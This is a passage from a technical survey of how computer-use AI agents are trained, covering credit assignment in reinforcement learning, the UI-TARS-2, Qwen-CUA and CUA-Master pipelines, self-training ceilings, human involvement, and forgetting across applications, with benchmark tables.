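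These errors tend to average out, since harmful actions occur more often in failures and useful ones in successes. But averaging takes many attempts. If one choice at step 40 raises the chance of finishing the task from 25% to 30%, it takes about 640 attempts with each alternative before the difference reaches two standard errors. A typical group has eight or sixteen attempts, and most of them may never reach the same situation. Longer tasks make this problem worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, treats it as the central technical problem in training such agents.

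One remedy is to train a second model, called a critic or value model, to estimate the chance of success from each situation. Write this estimate as $V(s_t)$. Before the final reward arrives, the credit for a step is roughly the change it causes:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the bookmark example, the estimate might be 0.8 with the page open and 0.5 after the agent closes it, so the click that closed it gets −0.3. Reopening the page then gets +0.3. If the critic's estimates are good, the mistake isn't rewarded even when the attempt succeeds.

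Another remedy, from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), needs no critic. It finds situations that occur in several attempts and compares what the agent did next. In an online shop, for example, attempts that reach the same results page may continue to the first item, the second item or the next page, and the method ranks these choices by the rewards that followed. On phone tasks in *ClawGUI* (2026), it raised the success rate from 14.5% with ordinary GRPO to 17.1%, a small gain from a single comparison.

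The method can compare only situations that recur. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a step whose context appears only once in the batch gets no signal from the method. On a desktop, two attempts can soon differ in their open windows, file contents and recent actions, so exact matches may become rare late in a long task.

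The next screen can also help to assign credit. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the visible effect of each action into guidance. The model then scores its own text again with this guidance in view, and training moves it towards what looks better in hindsight. On OSWorld-Verified, this beat GRPO with outcome rewards by 1.9 points for one 8B model and by 4.1 points for another. *AgentOPSD* (2026) observes that finer credit usually requires a critic, a reward model or many extra attempts, which GRPO was meant to avoid.

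Xue, Peng and colleagues use a simpler method to account for differences in length. They divide an attempt's advantage by its number of steps and train on each step separately. A success with an advantage of 1.73 gives each action 0.173 if it took ten steps, but only 0.035 if it took fifty. This favours short solutions and stops long attempts from dominating the update, but it doesn't identify the important steps. *EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in online RL and scores 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with its predecessor's 56.7%. The task selection and other parts of the training also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to RL alone.

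### When to move from one method to the next

One reason to begin with imitation is that an agent that rarely succeeds learns little from GRPO, because in most groups every attempt fails and there is no difference in reward to learn from. Such an agent first needs examples from people or a stronger model. Once it succeeds regularly, rejection sampling makes those successes more reliable, and failures on tasks near the limit of its ability become useful for corrections or RL.

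EvoCUA found that a large cold start, the initial phase of imitation training, often gave good scores at first but produced a model that was harder to improve later. A small cold start followed by rejection sampling and preference training led to higher final scores. It is therefore reasonable to move on from imitation once the agent can use the interface and succeeds at some attempts on most tasks, without waiting for its imitation score to stop rising.

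The amount of computation RL requires is a reason to delay it. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes a run that took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 processors, or 61,440 processor-hours. Each of the 1,000 updates used up to 2,048 attempts, so the run may have involved up to about two million attempts. Every action in an attempt received the same credit, which made the training signal noisy, and the run needed a large volume of data to compensate.

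That run raised the score on held-out tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. The team chose the best checkpoint on those same tasks, so the peak may be slightly inflated, but the score was still 76.2% at the end. RL added only a few points for a model that had already imitated many good traces, but it also seems to disturb older skills less than imitation does.

### UI-TARS-2's training cycle

UI-TARS-2, which ByteDance released in September 2025, connects the three methods in a cycle. The latest model attempts tasks, and a check sorts its traces into good and weak ones. The good traces join the data for SFT. The weak ones go to continued pre-training, an earlier and broader stage that also uses tutorials, videos and general text. The developers then run each stage in turn on its updated data, finishing with RL, and the resulting model produces the next traces. They repeat SFT and RL more often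 than continued pre-training.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes this routing as a way to waste no data. A weak trace can still show what a menu contains or what happens after a click. But continued pre-training teaches a model to predict what comes next, so it could learn some of the errors, although traces from agents make up only a small part of the pre-training data. The report does not isolate the effect of the routing by comparing it with a version that discards the weak traces.

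Annotators corrected finished traces for the original UI-TARS, but for UI-TARS-2 they supervise the agent while it works in a virtual machine. At each step, the model proposes thoughts and actions, and the annotator either accepts one or writes a better one. The annotator sees the effect immediately and can continue the task from there.

The report calls this data "strictly *on-policy*", but that is only certain up to the first correction. After that, the annotator may steer the agent to screens it would not have reached by its own actions. The method still has an advantage over ordinary demonstrations, because the corrections begin where the current model goes wrong.

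For RL, the team chose proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic. In early tests, PPO earned higher and steadier training rewards than GRPO. At first, the critic often gave lower estimates to attempts that earned higher rewards. Before using it to guide the agent, the team therefore trained it on attempts from a fixed model until its estimates settled.

Long attempts required another adjustment. PPO gives the text at position $t$ credit for later changes in the critic's estimate, with less weight for more distant ones:

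$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \ldots$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 1,000 tokens later has practically no weight. UI-TARS-2 sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the sequence. For a 10,000-token sequence, $\lambda$ is 0.998 and a change 1,000 tokens later keeps about 13.5% of its weight, so early actions can receive direct credit for results much later in the task.

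The RL system is also asynchronous, so it updates the model as soon as enough traces are complete and leaves the unfinished ones for later updates. GRPO is less suited to this because it cannot calculate any advantage until the slowest attempt in a group ends. *Li²SAO* (2026) compared RL methods and found that this wait left GRPO's data furthest behind the model in training. Asynchronous training with a critic also uses some outdated data, so developers may limit how far the data can lag. Qwen-CUA's system, which is asynchronous despite using groups, allows a lag of at most four updates.

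The UI-TARS-2 report gives scores before and after RL.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| 15 browser games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

By the rule of thumb used for UI-TARS, the gains on the first three benchmarks are each about two standard errors. Together they make a real improvement likely. Most of the RL tasks outside the games took place in a browser, so the gains on desktops and phones also suggest that some of the skills carry over. The OSWorld score of 47.5% was strong in 2025 but is far below current results. (EvoCUA's comparison lists a September 2025 version of UI-TARS-2 at 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified.)

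The developers did not train one model on everything at once, because tasks such as games and web searches differ so much in length and in the actions they need that joint RL was unstable and expensive. They trained a specialist for each area from the same SFT model, and then averaged the specialists' weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,\quad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

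Here $\theta_k$ is the full set of weights of specialist $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its share. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point often remain close enough for averaging to work, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. The report says the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each area, with no further training. SEAgent instead had to train a new generalist on its specialists' traces. The UI-TARS-2 team also tried training one model on the same tasks with two sets of tools. This transferred more skill between the tool sets than merging did, but required more resources.

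### Restarting or continuing

After each round, a developer can continue training the latest model, as in UI-TARS, or return to an earlier one and train it on better data, as in STaR. With $M_0$ as the earlier model and $D_n$ as the data available in round $n$, the two options are

$$\text{continue:}\quad M_{n+1} = \text{FineTune}(M_n, D_n)$$

$$\text{restart:}\quad M_{n+1} = \text{FineTune}(M_0, D_n)$$

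Qwen-CUA, from August 2026, restarts training from the same model, $M_0$, in each round. $M_0$ is a checkpoint from "mid-training", the stage between general pre-training and training as an agent. Each round begins with a review of the latest agent's failures. Updated teacher models demonstrate the tasks it couldn't solve, people record more traces, and the developers add data for applications in which the agent is weak. They then train a fresh copy of $M_0$ on the revised collection.

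The fresh SFT model attempts each candidate RL task eight times. The developers drop the tasks it never solves as too hard for now and the tasks it always solves as already learned, then run RL on the rest. Eight attempts measure difficulty only roughly, but a task dropped as too hard can return in a later round if the next SFT model does better on it.

Restarting avoids what the report calls "inherited optimization drift". When a developer continues from the last model, every earlier update remains in the weights. Suppose a judge in round 2 wrongly accepts traces in which the agent finishes without saving. Deleting those traces in round 3 doesn't undo their effect on the model. The model may also repeat the mistake in its new traces, and a judge that missed it once may accept it again. If the developer restarts instead, the next model never trains on the deleted traces. Restarting also prevents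 narrow habits from one round's choice of tasks from accumulating in the weights.

After a restart, the fresh model will still learn the bad habit if the collection contains traces that show it. Restarting also discards whatever RL changed in the previous model, unless the developers find a way to put the improvement into the new data.

There is little direct evidence on how much restarting helps. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. But the team changed the teachers, data and tasks between rounds, and did not report a matching series of rounds in which training continued from the previous model. EvoCUA's experiments with repeated rejection sampling on OpenCUA-72B include both restarting and continuing.

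| Round | Starting model | Training samples | Gain over OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenCUA-72B | 20,000 | 2.61 points |
| 2 | The model from round 1 | 226,000 | 6.79 points |
| 3 | OpenCUA-72B again | 1 million, from all three rounds | 8.12 points |

The restarted model did best, but it also had more than four times as much data as the model before it. Continued training also brought a large gain at least once, in round 2.

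Restarting takes more compute as the data grows. If every round adds the same amount of data and the developer keeps it all, restarting each time means processing 55 rounds' worth of data over ten rounds, compared with 10 if the developer continues training on only the new data. The developer also has to store the old traces or be able to replace them, and both would be harder if the traces came from users' private work.

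It also makes the process repeated retraining rather than continuous learning. No model in the Qwen-CUA series accumulates experience from round to round. People and teacher models revise a dataset, and each new agent learns its contents from scratch. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar accounting program on Monday will have the same weights on Tuesday. The program can affect a later model only if the developers notice the agent's weakness, collect suitable data and complete another training run.

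## What limits the gains, and how much human work remains

Zelikman and colleagues found with STaR that a model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from tasks it never solves. This supports a common argument that training an agent on its own filtered successes mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Yu and colleagues call this kind of training "closed-world" and expect diminishing returns from it. They designed CUA-Master (November 2026) to bring in outside knowledge.

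### The case for a ceiling

The effect of filtering on a single task can be written as a formula. Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent produces trace $\tau$, and $c(\tau)$ the probability that the judge accepts it. If the next model imitates the accepted traces perfectly, its probability of producing $\tau$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)\,c(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi(\tau')\,c(\tau')}$$

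Filtering changes how often each trace occurs, but it can't add a trace that the model has zero probability of producing. Although a language model gives almost every action at least a tiny probability, a success that occurs once in a million attempts will in practice never reach the training set.

The judge's mistakes also limit the gains. The judge in the earlier filtering example accepts 85% of successes and 10% of failures, so one round of perfect imitation would raise an agent's success rate from 5% to 31%. The results of later rounds depend on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

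| Round | The judge errs at random | The judge always makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 31% |
| 3 | 97% | 31% |

In the middle column, each failure has an independent 10% chance of passing the judge, so every round removes more failures. In the last column, the judge always accepts certain failures, such as an unsaved file that looks saved. After the first round, the agent produces only traces that this judge accepts, so filtering them again changes nothing. Real judges fall between these two cases, and real agents imitate their training traces imperfectly.

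### Checking one's own work

The argument is strongest when the model also judges its own attempts, because then no new information seems to enter. But a model may be better at recognising a good result than at producing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this "generation-verification gap" by comparing two accuracies. The first is the chance that a single answer is correct. The second is the chance that an answer is correct when a verifier has picked it from $n$ candidates:

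$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) > \text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$$

When this inequality holds, the picked answers are better than the model's average answer, so training on them can improve the model.

The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote among the model's own answers, which beat single answers on three of the paper's test sets. Voting reinforces whichever answer is most common, so it can also entrench a mistake. If each of three independent answers has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 64.8% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance and all the wrong answers agree, that falls to 35.2%.

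*Mind the Gap* (2024) sets out conditions for this kind of self-improvement. The model's attempts have to vary, because the verifier can't select better ones if the model always gives its single most likely answer. The verifier's scores also have to be informative. If it accepts successes and failures at the same rate, the success rate doesn't change.

An attempt at a computer task changes the state of a machine rather than producing a short answer, so developers can't easily compare attempts by majority vote and usually need a judge to decide whether each one succeeded. Judging an attempt is often easier than carrying out the task. A model can confirm that a slide has the right title by reading one screen, while changing the title takes several correct actions. UI-TARS-2 improved during reinforcement learning partly by using its own judgments of its attempts, which suggests that it judges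 attempts better than it carries out tasks. This advantage disappears when the agent and the judge misread the same screen in the same way.

### Narrowing over repeated rounds

Repeated training on a model's own output may also make its behaviour less varied. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

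Training on its own traces can also make an agent lose its less common methods. Suppose an agent uses a menu in 90% of its successful attempts at a task and a keyboard shortcut in the other 10%. If the developer keeps eight successful traces, there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that none of them includes the shortcut. The next model will then use the shortcut less often, and after a few rounds it may be gone. This matters if a software update later removes the menu item.

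Model collapse is an imperfect comparison because an agent's trace contains screens that real software produced, and those do not degrade from round to round. The filter also removes many bad outputs before training. But the agent's reasoning and choice of actions can still become less varied, and so can the tasks if a model writes them.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

RL has a similar limit, because it can't reward a success that never occurs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes three agents from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng. Before RL, the team ran each candidate task at least five times and kept the tasks whose results varied, so a task that the agent failed every time would not enter the initial pool.

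Training on tasks the agent can sometimes solve may still teach it skills that bring harder ones within reach. Detecting this requires measuring both the success rate on a single attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts. Suppose an agent solves each task in half of a benchmark 40% of the time and never solves the rest, so its single-attempt success rate is 20%. If training raises the 40% to 80%, that rate doubles, but the agent still can't solve the other half. If it had learned to solve some of those tasks, the share solved at least once would rise above half.

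Large gains can come from reliability alone. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld repeatedly, it solved many tasks in some runs but not in others. Solving those tasks every time would have added 5 to 20 points to its score without any new ability. The original UI-TARS gained less than that from its preference stage.

The NorthCUA team's scores show how the agents changed at each stage of training. The agents first trained broadly on more than 100,000 traces, then learned to imitate about 3,000 long traces that had passed a verifier. In the last stage, they practised with RL on about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks.

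| Agent | Stage | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | Broad training | 68.7% | 0.9% | 24.2% |
| | Long traces | 76.1% | 12.0% | 40.9% |
| | RL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 45.6% |
| 35 billion | Broad training | 68.3% | 2.8% | 25.6% |
| | Long traces | 83.3% | 18.5% | 46.3% |
| | RL | 85.3% | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| 397 billion | Broad training | 75.8% | 9.3% | 30.6% |
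| | Long traces | 85.9% | 27.3% | 63.6% |
| | RL | 88.6% | 30.6% | 66.8% |

Imitating the long traces brought much larger gains than RL. The middle-sized agent earned more partial credit after RL but didn't complete any more tasks than before. CUA-Master gained more from its RL stage, about 15 points each on OSWorld 2.0 and on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long tasks. We can't tell from single-attempt scores whether either system acquired new abilities. A rise from 10% to 25%, for example, could come entirely from tasks the agent used to solve once in twenty attempts.

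### What the environment adds

The formula for filtering leaves out much of what happens in practice. A verifier that opens a saved file gives the model new information from the computer, rather than from the model's beliefs about its own work. A pass-or-fail verdict provides little information per attempt, at most one bit, and about 0.14 bits on average if the agent succeeds only 2% of the time.

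An agent can learn more from the software's responses than from the final check. In one example from the NorthCUA team, an agent had to build a sales dashboard with vertical columns in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. When it set the "Vertical" option to true, the program drew horizontal bars. The agent found the right setting during the attempt but failed the final check because it had left the columns in the default colours.

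A model then turned this experience into written instructions, which included setting the option to false and assigning the colours explicitly. A new attempt with these instructions, starting from the original files, passed all 26 final checks. The agent had to try the option and look at the result to learn that "Vertical" meant the opposite of what it seemed to, since it could hardly have worked this out from general knowledge.

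Exploration doesn't give an agent everything it needs. Xue and colleagues found that most failures remaining after ACuRL training came from gaps in knowledge and planning, stopping too early, or repeating the same actions. Practice on filtered traces should help with early stopping and repetition, but missing knowledge has to come from the software, documents, or a person or model that already has it.

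### How CUA-Master learns from videos

Yu and colleagues took much of that knowledge from instructional videos. Their pipeline relies on a strong general model, which they call the annotator.

1. A program searches YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for tutorials on more than 650 applications and removes duplicates, advertisements and other unsuitable videos.
2. The annotator scores the remaining videos and divides the useful ones into separate tasks.
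3. To recover the actions, the system looks for moments when the narrator uses a word such as "click" or "drag" and the picture changes at about the same time. The annotator examines the frames before and after, and writes down the action and its position on the screen.
4. The annotator breaks each task into reusable abilities, such as exporting a chart. It records what each ability requires and how to check the result.
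5. The annotator combines compatible abilities into new tasks, each with a starting state and a verifier. The team can make a task harder by including more abilities or more applications.
6. An agent attempts the new tasks on virtual machines, and the traces that pass the verifier join the training data.

Training consisted of three rounds of SFT followed by RL. The SFT rounds added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks with their traces. Each round restarted from the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, and used all the data collected so far. Between rounds, the team looked for the applications and types of work where the agent failed, and used what it found to direct the next search. The share of tasks in software development, science and productivity tools rose, while the share in business administration fell. The RL stage used about 12,000 tasks.

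| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | CUA-Master-27B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 25.6 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 30.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 0.8 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam, fully completed | 1.3 | 25.0 | 23.7 |

These gains are far too large to be noise. But the training data grew in every round, so the rising scores don't separate the effect of targeting the agent's weaknesses from the effect of having more data. Qwen3.8-27B, a later general model of the same size from Alibaba, also scored 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.5 on OSWorld 2.0. CUA-Master's clearest advantage over it was on WeaveBench, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 14.1.

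Yu and colleagues also found that stronger annotators consistently led to larger gains. When the agent from each round annotated the videos for the next, it still improved, but only a little. This is the most direct evidence for the ceiling argument among these systems, because even with new videos coming in, a model that annotated them itself learned less than one with a stronger annotator.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the teacher's work was responsible. As the annotator, the teacher has eight jobs, from rating videos to diagnosing failed attempts. A weak annotator might write poor tasks, misread the clicks in a video, or miss the step at which an attempt went wrong. If only one of these jobs requires a stronger model, developers could use the agent itself for the rest.

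### Building on partial progress

Under the ceiling argument, the agent must produce each success in a single run, which makes the limit look lower than it is on long tasks. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. It will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the developer saves the machine's state after each completed stage and lets the agent retry from there, the agent needs about ten attempts per stage, or 30 in all, to produce a full trace.

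CUA-Master's retry system applies this idea. When an attempt fails, the annotator looks for the first step where the machine's state departed from what the task required. The system restores the last good snapshot before that step, and the agent continues with a short description of the problem, for example that the output file is missing from the expected folder. The annotator is told not to reveal the next action, a click position or a command. Only the most efficient successful branch goes into the training data.

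Yu and colleagues compared this with restarting every failed attempt from the beginning. Both methods had the same retry budget.

| Abilities the task combines | Applications | Success with full restarts | Success with snapshots and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 31.5% | 83.7% |
| 40 | 3 | 14.6% | 49.8% |
| 50 | 8 | 0.0% | 18.7% |

The third row is about as difficult as the average task in Agents' Last Exam. In the last row, ordinary filtering would have kept nothing. The snapshot method also gave the agent hints that the restarts lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much the snapshots alone contributed. The percentages are success rates for collecting data with assistance, and a trained agent working alone has neither the snapshots nor the hints.

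The NorthCUA team uses a similar method for tasks that ordinary attempts fail to solve. A planning model reads the request and the verifier, then divides the task into milestones, each with its own check. When the agent reaches a milestone, the system saves the machine's state and the agent's notes and context. Several new attempts can then start from that point.

In one case, the agent had to build a futuristic greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender, starting from an empty scene. One attempt failed at the first milestone because a ring in the frame didn't meet the posts. Others produced a sound frame, and the agent furnished the building from there. One later branch left the glass opaque, which hid the interior. Two others started from the same furnished scene, made the glass clear and passed all the checks without rebuilding anything.

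A saved milestone doesn't count as success on the full task; the original verifier still has to approve the final result. The team doesn't splice parts of failed branches into the accepted trace, and it keeps any hints in the training example because the agent chose its actions with those hints in view. The team presents the method through case studies like this one, so the method's effect on the success rate is harder to judge than the effect of CUA-Master's retries.

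These methods weaken the claim that an agent can learn only from whole tasks it already solves. But the agent still has to complete each stage at least occasionally, and a person or an automated system has to choose the milestones and check them.

### Who still does the work

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes one of the most automated pipelines. Strong general models first list each application's functions and the abilities a task might require, such as tracking information over many steps. The models use these lists to write tasks and prepare the files, accounts and records each task needs. They also write a verifier when a program can reliably check the result.

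After the agent attempts the tasks, a model judges the individual steps. It keeps stretches of a trace that make progress, the first step where the agent reconsiders its approach, and the steps it takes to recover from an error, so even failed attempts can contribute to SFT. The team found this at least as effective as training on complete traces chosen by verifiers, and easier to extend. The team uses verifiers only for RL, where a wrong reward does more harm.

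Another model examines each failed task in the evaluation set. It first classifies the failure as the agent's fault or the result of a broken environment, task or verifier. It then assigns the agent's failures to causes such as missing knowledge of an application or ignoring a condition in the request. The system ranks the most common and serious weaknesses and writes new tasks to address them. People mainly design the system, supervise it and step in when something needs changing. The agent practises on more than 100 real devices, and people also inspect faulty phones by hand before the scheduler uses them again.

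The table compares this pipeline with four others.

| System | Who writes the tasks | Who or what checks success | Who finds wrong steps | Who chooses what to practise next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | People and models | Rules, a scoring model and annotators | Annotators | Annotators and developers |
| UI-TARS-2 | Developers, with help from models | Scripts, reference answers and the agent itself | Annotators, while the agent works | Developers |
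| ACuRL | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini and a small open model | Nobody, since rewards cover whole attempts | GPT-5, using measured success rates |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Strong general models | Strong general models and the verifiers they write | Strong general models | Strong general models, under human supervision |
| CUA-Master | The annotator model, from people's videos | Verifiers that the annotator writes | The annotator model | The team, from an analysis of failures |

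In all five projects, developers also decided when to stop training, chose which model to release, and built the infrastructure. Yu and colleagues, for instance, prepared the basic virtual machines by hand before a program generated variations of them. In the NorthCUA project, people reviewed the tasks used for RL.

People now mostly design and supervise the systems that produce training examples, instead of producing the examples themselves. Models stronger than the agent do much of the work people used to do, which is cheaper but still leaves the agent dependent on outside help.

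### What "no human data" means

Xue and colleagues say that ACuRL adapts agents "with zero human data", meaning only that nobody demonstrated or labelled anything for this training. The system still relies on documents that people made, and on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are both much more capable general models than the agent it trains.

Xue and colleagues reply that the gains can't come from GPT-5's greater ability, because GPT-5 can't operate a graphical interface. But a teacher that can't operate an interface can still help by deciding what is worth practising and recognising success.

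The better evidence is that tasks generated by Qwen3-VL-8B also raised the agent's score on Impress, though by less than GPT-5's tasks did. The agent was itself Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests that it may not need a stronger model to generate its training tasks. But the 2.5-point gain amounts to fewer than three test tasks, and the judge still used GPT-5-mini.

A small model can improve for a long time by learning from better ones. The best available agent has no stronger model to learn from, so its developer must rely on people, verifiers, the environment or the agent itself. CUA-Master's results show that a 27-billion-parameter model can come close to much larger ones with good teaching, but not that the same process would improve the best model further.

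### Crediting a gain to the agent's own experience

A higher score after a round of practice may come from the agent's experience, or from extra computation, a better teacher, familiarity with the test software or luck. Developers can rule out the other explanations with suitable comparisons.

The comparison model should receive the same number of updates on data that doesn't come from the new practice. Xue and colleagues did something similar in their Impress experiment, where one agent got new tasks each round and another kept a fixed set. Both received 225 updates, so extra training can't explain the difference in their scores. But both agents also learned from their own attempts, so the experiment shows the value of new tasks, not of the agent's own traces. Testing the traces would require a third agent trained on another model's attempts at the same tasks.

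Collecting traces also takes computation, often more than training does. A method that uses 64 attempts per task should be compared with one given the same amount of computation, perhaps for a longer search or more demonstrations from a teacher.

**A fixed teacher.** If the team switches to a stronger annotator or judge between rounds, the agent may improve because its teacher did. CUA-Master's annotator experiment shows that this effect can be large, and Qwen-CUA's results have the same problem. The simplest remedy is to use the same teacher in every round. Reporting the teacher's own score on the benchmark would also help.

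**Unseen applications.** An agent may improve on a test because it practised with the same software. CUA-Master's list of applications includes GIMP, VLC and Thunderbird, all of which appear in OSWorld. Yu and colleagues also tested the agent on Windows and macOS, where it scored 12.6 to 15.6 points higher than the starting model on three benchmarks. They present this as evidence of generalisation, but their training infrastructure already included machines with both systems. A stricter test would evaluate the agent only on applications excluded from the video search, task generation and practice. Even then, the base model's general training may have included text about those applications.

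**Repeated runs.** To measure how much results vary between training runs, the developer has to repeat the training, because testing one model several times only shows how much that model's results vary. Suppose separate training runs with the same settings differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs of each method, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a real gain of 3 points could easily be missed. With five runs of each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and a gain of 3 points would usually stand out. Most teams can't afford this for a large agent, but they could repeat the comparison on a small model and train the large one once.

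## Learning new software without losing old skills

Users install new programs and update old ones, so an agent that keeps learning has to train on one program after another. Because all of its skills depend on the same weights, training on a new program can damage what it learned about an earlier one. For example, an agent might practise in a photo editor whose dialogs have the OK button at the lower left. It may then start clicking the lower-left button in a spreadsheet program it learned earlier, where that button is Cancel. The photo editor's traces contain no spreadsheets, so nothing in the training corrects the mistake.

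Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual GUI Agent Learning over Application Streams*, give a condition for this kind of damage. Training relies on the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step the opposite way. One step of training on the new program changes the loss on the old program by about

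$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients for the two programs and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the update helps with both programs. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (1, 2) for the new program and (1, −1) for the old one have a product of −1, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the old loss by about 0.1.

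Practice in one program can also carry over to another. To export a file from either LibreOffice Calc or the image editor GIMP, an agent opens the File menu, chooses Export and fills in a dialog, so learning to do this in one should help in the other.

### Measuring what an agent keeps

In one ACuRL experiment, Xue and colleagues trained a Qwen3-VL-8B agent on Impress, then on KAlgebra, then on Calc. They tested it on all three programs at each stage.

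| Training so far | Impress | KAlgebra | Calc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Impress | 39.2% | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| Impress, KAlgebra | 35.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Impress, KAlgebra, Calc | 35.4% | 22.6% | 19.7% |

Average performance is the mean of the last row, 25.9%. For the other measures, let $R_{t,j}$ be the score on program $j$ after stage $t$, $b_j$ the score before any training, and $N$ the number of programs. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-AC*, define two kinds of transfer:

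$$\text{backward} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\big(R_{N,j} - R_{j,j}\big), \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\big(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\big)$$

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier program with the score just after the agent learned it. Impress lost 3.8 points and KAlgebra gained 2.1, so the average is about −0.9. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to measure forgetting, with negative values meaning a loss. Forward transfer measures how much earlier practice helped with a program before the agent trained on it. The forward transfer here is about 4 points, mostly because practice on Impress raised the KAlgebra score from 9.7% to 17.2%.

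In backward transfer, a gain on one program can hide a loss on another. Shang and colleagues avoid this with a measure called retained performance, which counts only losses:

$$\text{RP} = 1 - \frac{\sum \max(b - s,\ 0)}{\sum b}$$

Here, $s$ is the agent's current score on an earlier program and $b$ is its best score on that program before the current stage. The agent in the table retained 93.6%. However, an agent's best earlier score is usually partly due to luck, so retained performance tends to fall below 100% even when the agent has forgotten nothing.

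### What ACuRL's agents gained and lost

Agents can struggle even with familiar software when its version or environment changes. Xue and colleagues tested agents on the same tasks after changing the version of LibreOffice, moving from Ubuntu to Windows, or lowering the screen resolution to 1280 × 800. Without further training, the agents' success rates fell by as much as 51% in relative terms. Three rounds of ACuRL training in the changed environments then raised the scores by up to 145% after version or platform changes and by 77% after the resolution change.

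These percentages make the changes look larger than they are because the starting scores are low. The team measured the recovery on Calc, where the two untrained agents solve only 6.5% and 15.3% of tasks even in the standard setup. An agent that fell from 15.3% to 7.5% and then improved by 145% would score about 18%.

The team also trained a separate agent on each of six programs, in three rounds of 75 updates. All twelve scores on the practised programs rose by 3 to 29 points.

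| Program | Test tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress | 107 | 31.1% to 40.7% | 27.0% to 39.2% |
| Calc | 107 | 6.5% to 9.0% | 15.3% to 24.2% |
| Writer | 83 | 15.7% to 22.5% | 18.9% to 30.1% |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 35.5% to 57.8% | 51.1% to 80.0% |
| KAlgebra | 31 | 10.8% to 28.0% | 9.7% to 26.9% |
| Celestia | 33 | 17.2% to 24.2% | 10.1% to 18.2% |

If training had no effect, all twelve scores would rise by chance only about once in 4,000 experiments, so the agents clearly learned something. The size of each gain is much less certain. The 29-point gain on Thunderbird, for instance, amounts to about four test tasks.

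Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting on programs the agent hadn't practised. The largest final loss was 4.1 points on Celestia, equivalent to little more than one task. When the Qwen agent learned five programs in a row, its average score over all six rose from 22.0% to 31.7%, and its backward transfer was slightly positive.

The UI-TARS agent did less well when it learned Impress, KAlgebra and Calc in turn. Its Impress score fell from 40.7% to 36.7% after it learned KAlgebra, and to 33.9% after it learned Calc. That drop is about 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors by the rule of thumb applied to UI-TARS above, so it is probably more than noise. The agent's final Calc score of 6.6% was no better than before any training. Yet its average over the six programs rose at every stage, mainly because it improved on Thunderbird, Writer and Celestia, which it had never practised. "No catastrophic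 forgetting" is a fair description of these results, but the agent still lost about 70% of what it had gained on Impress.

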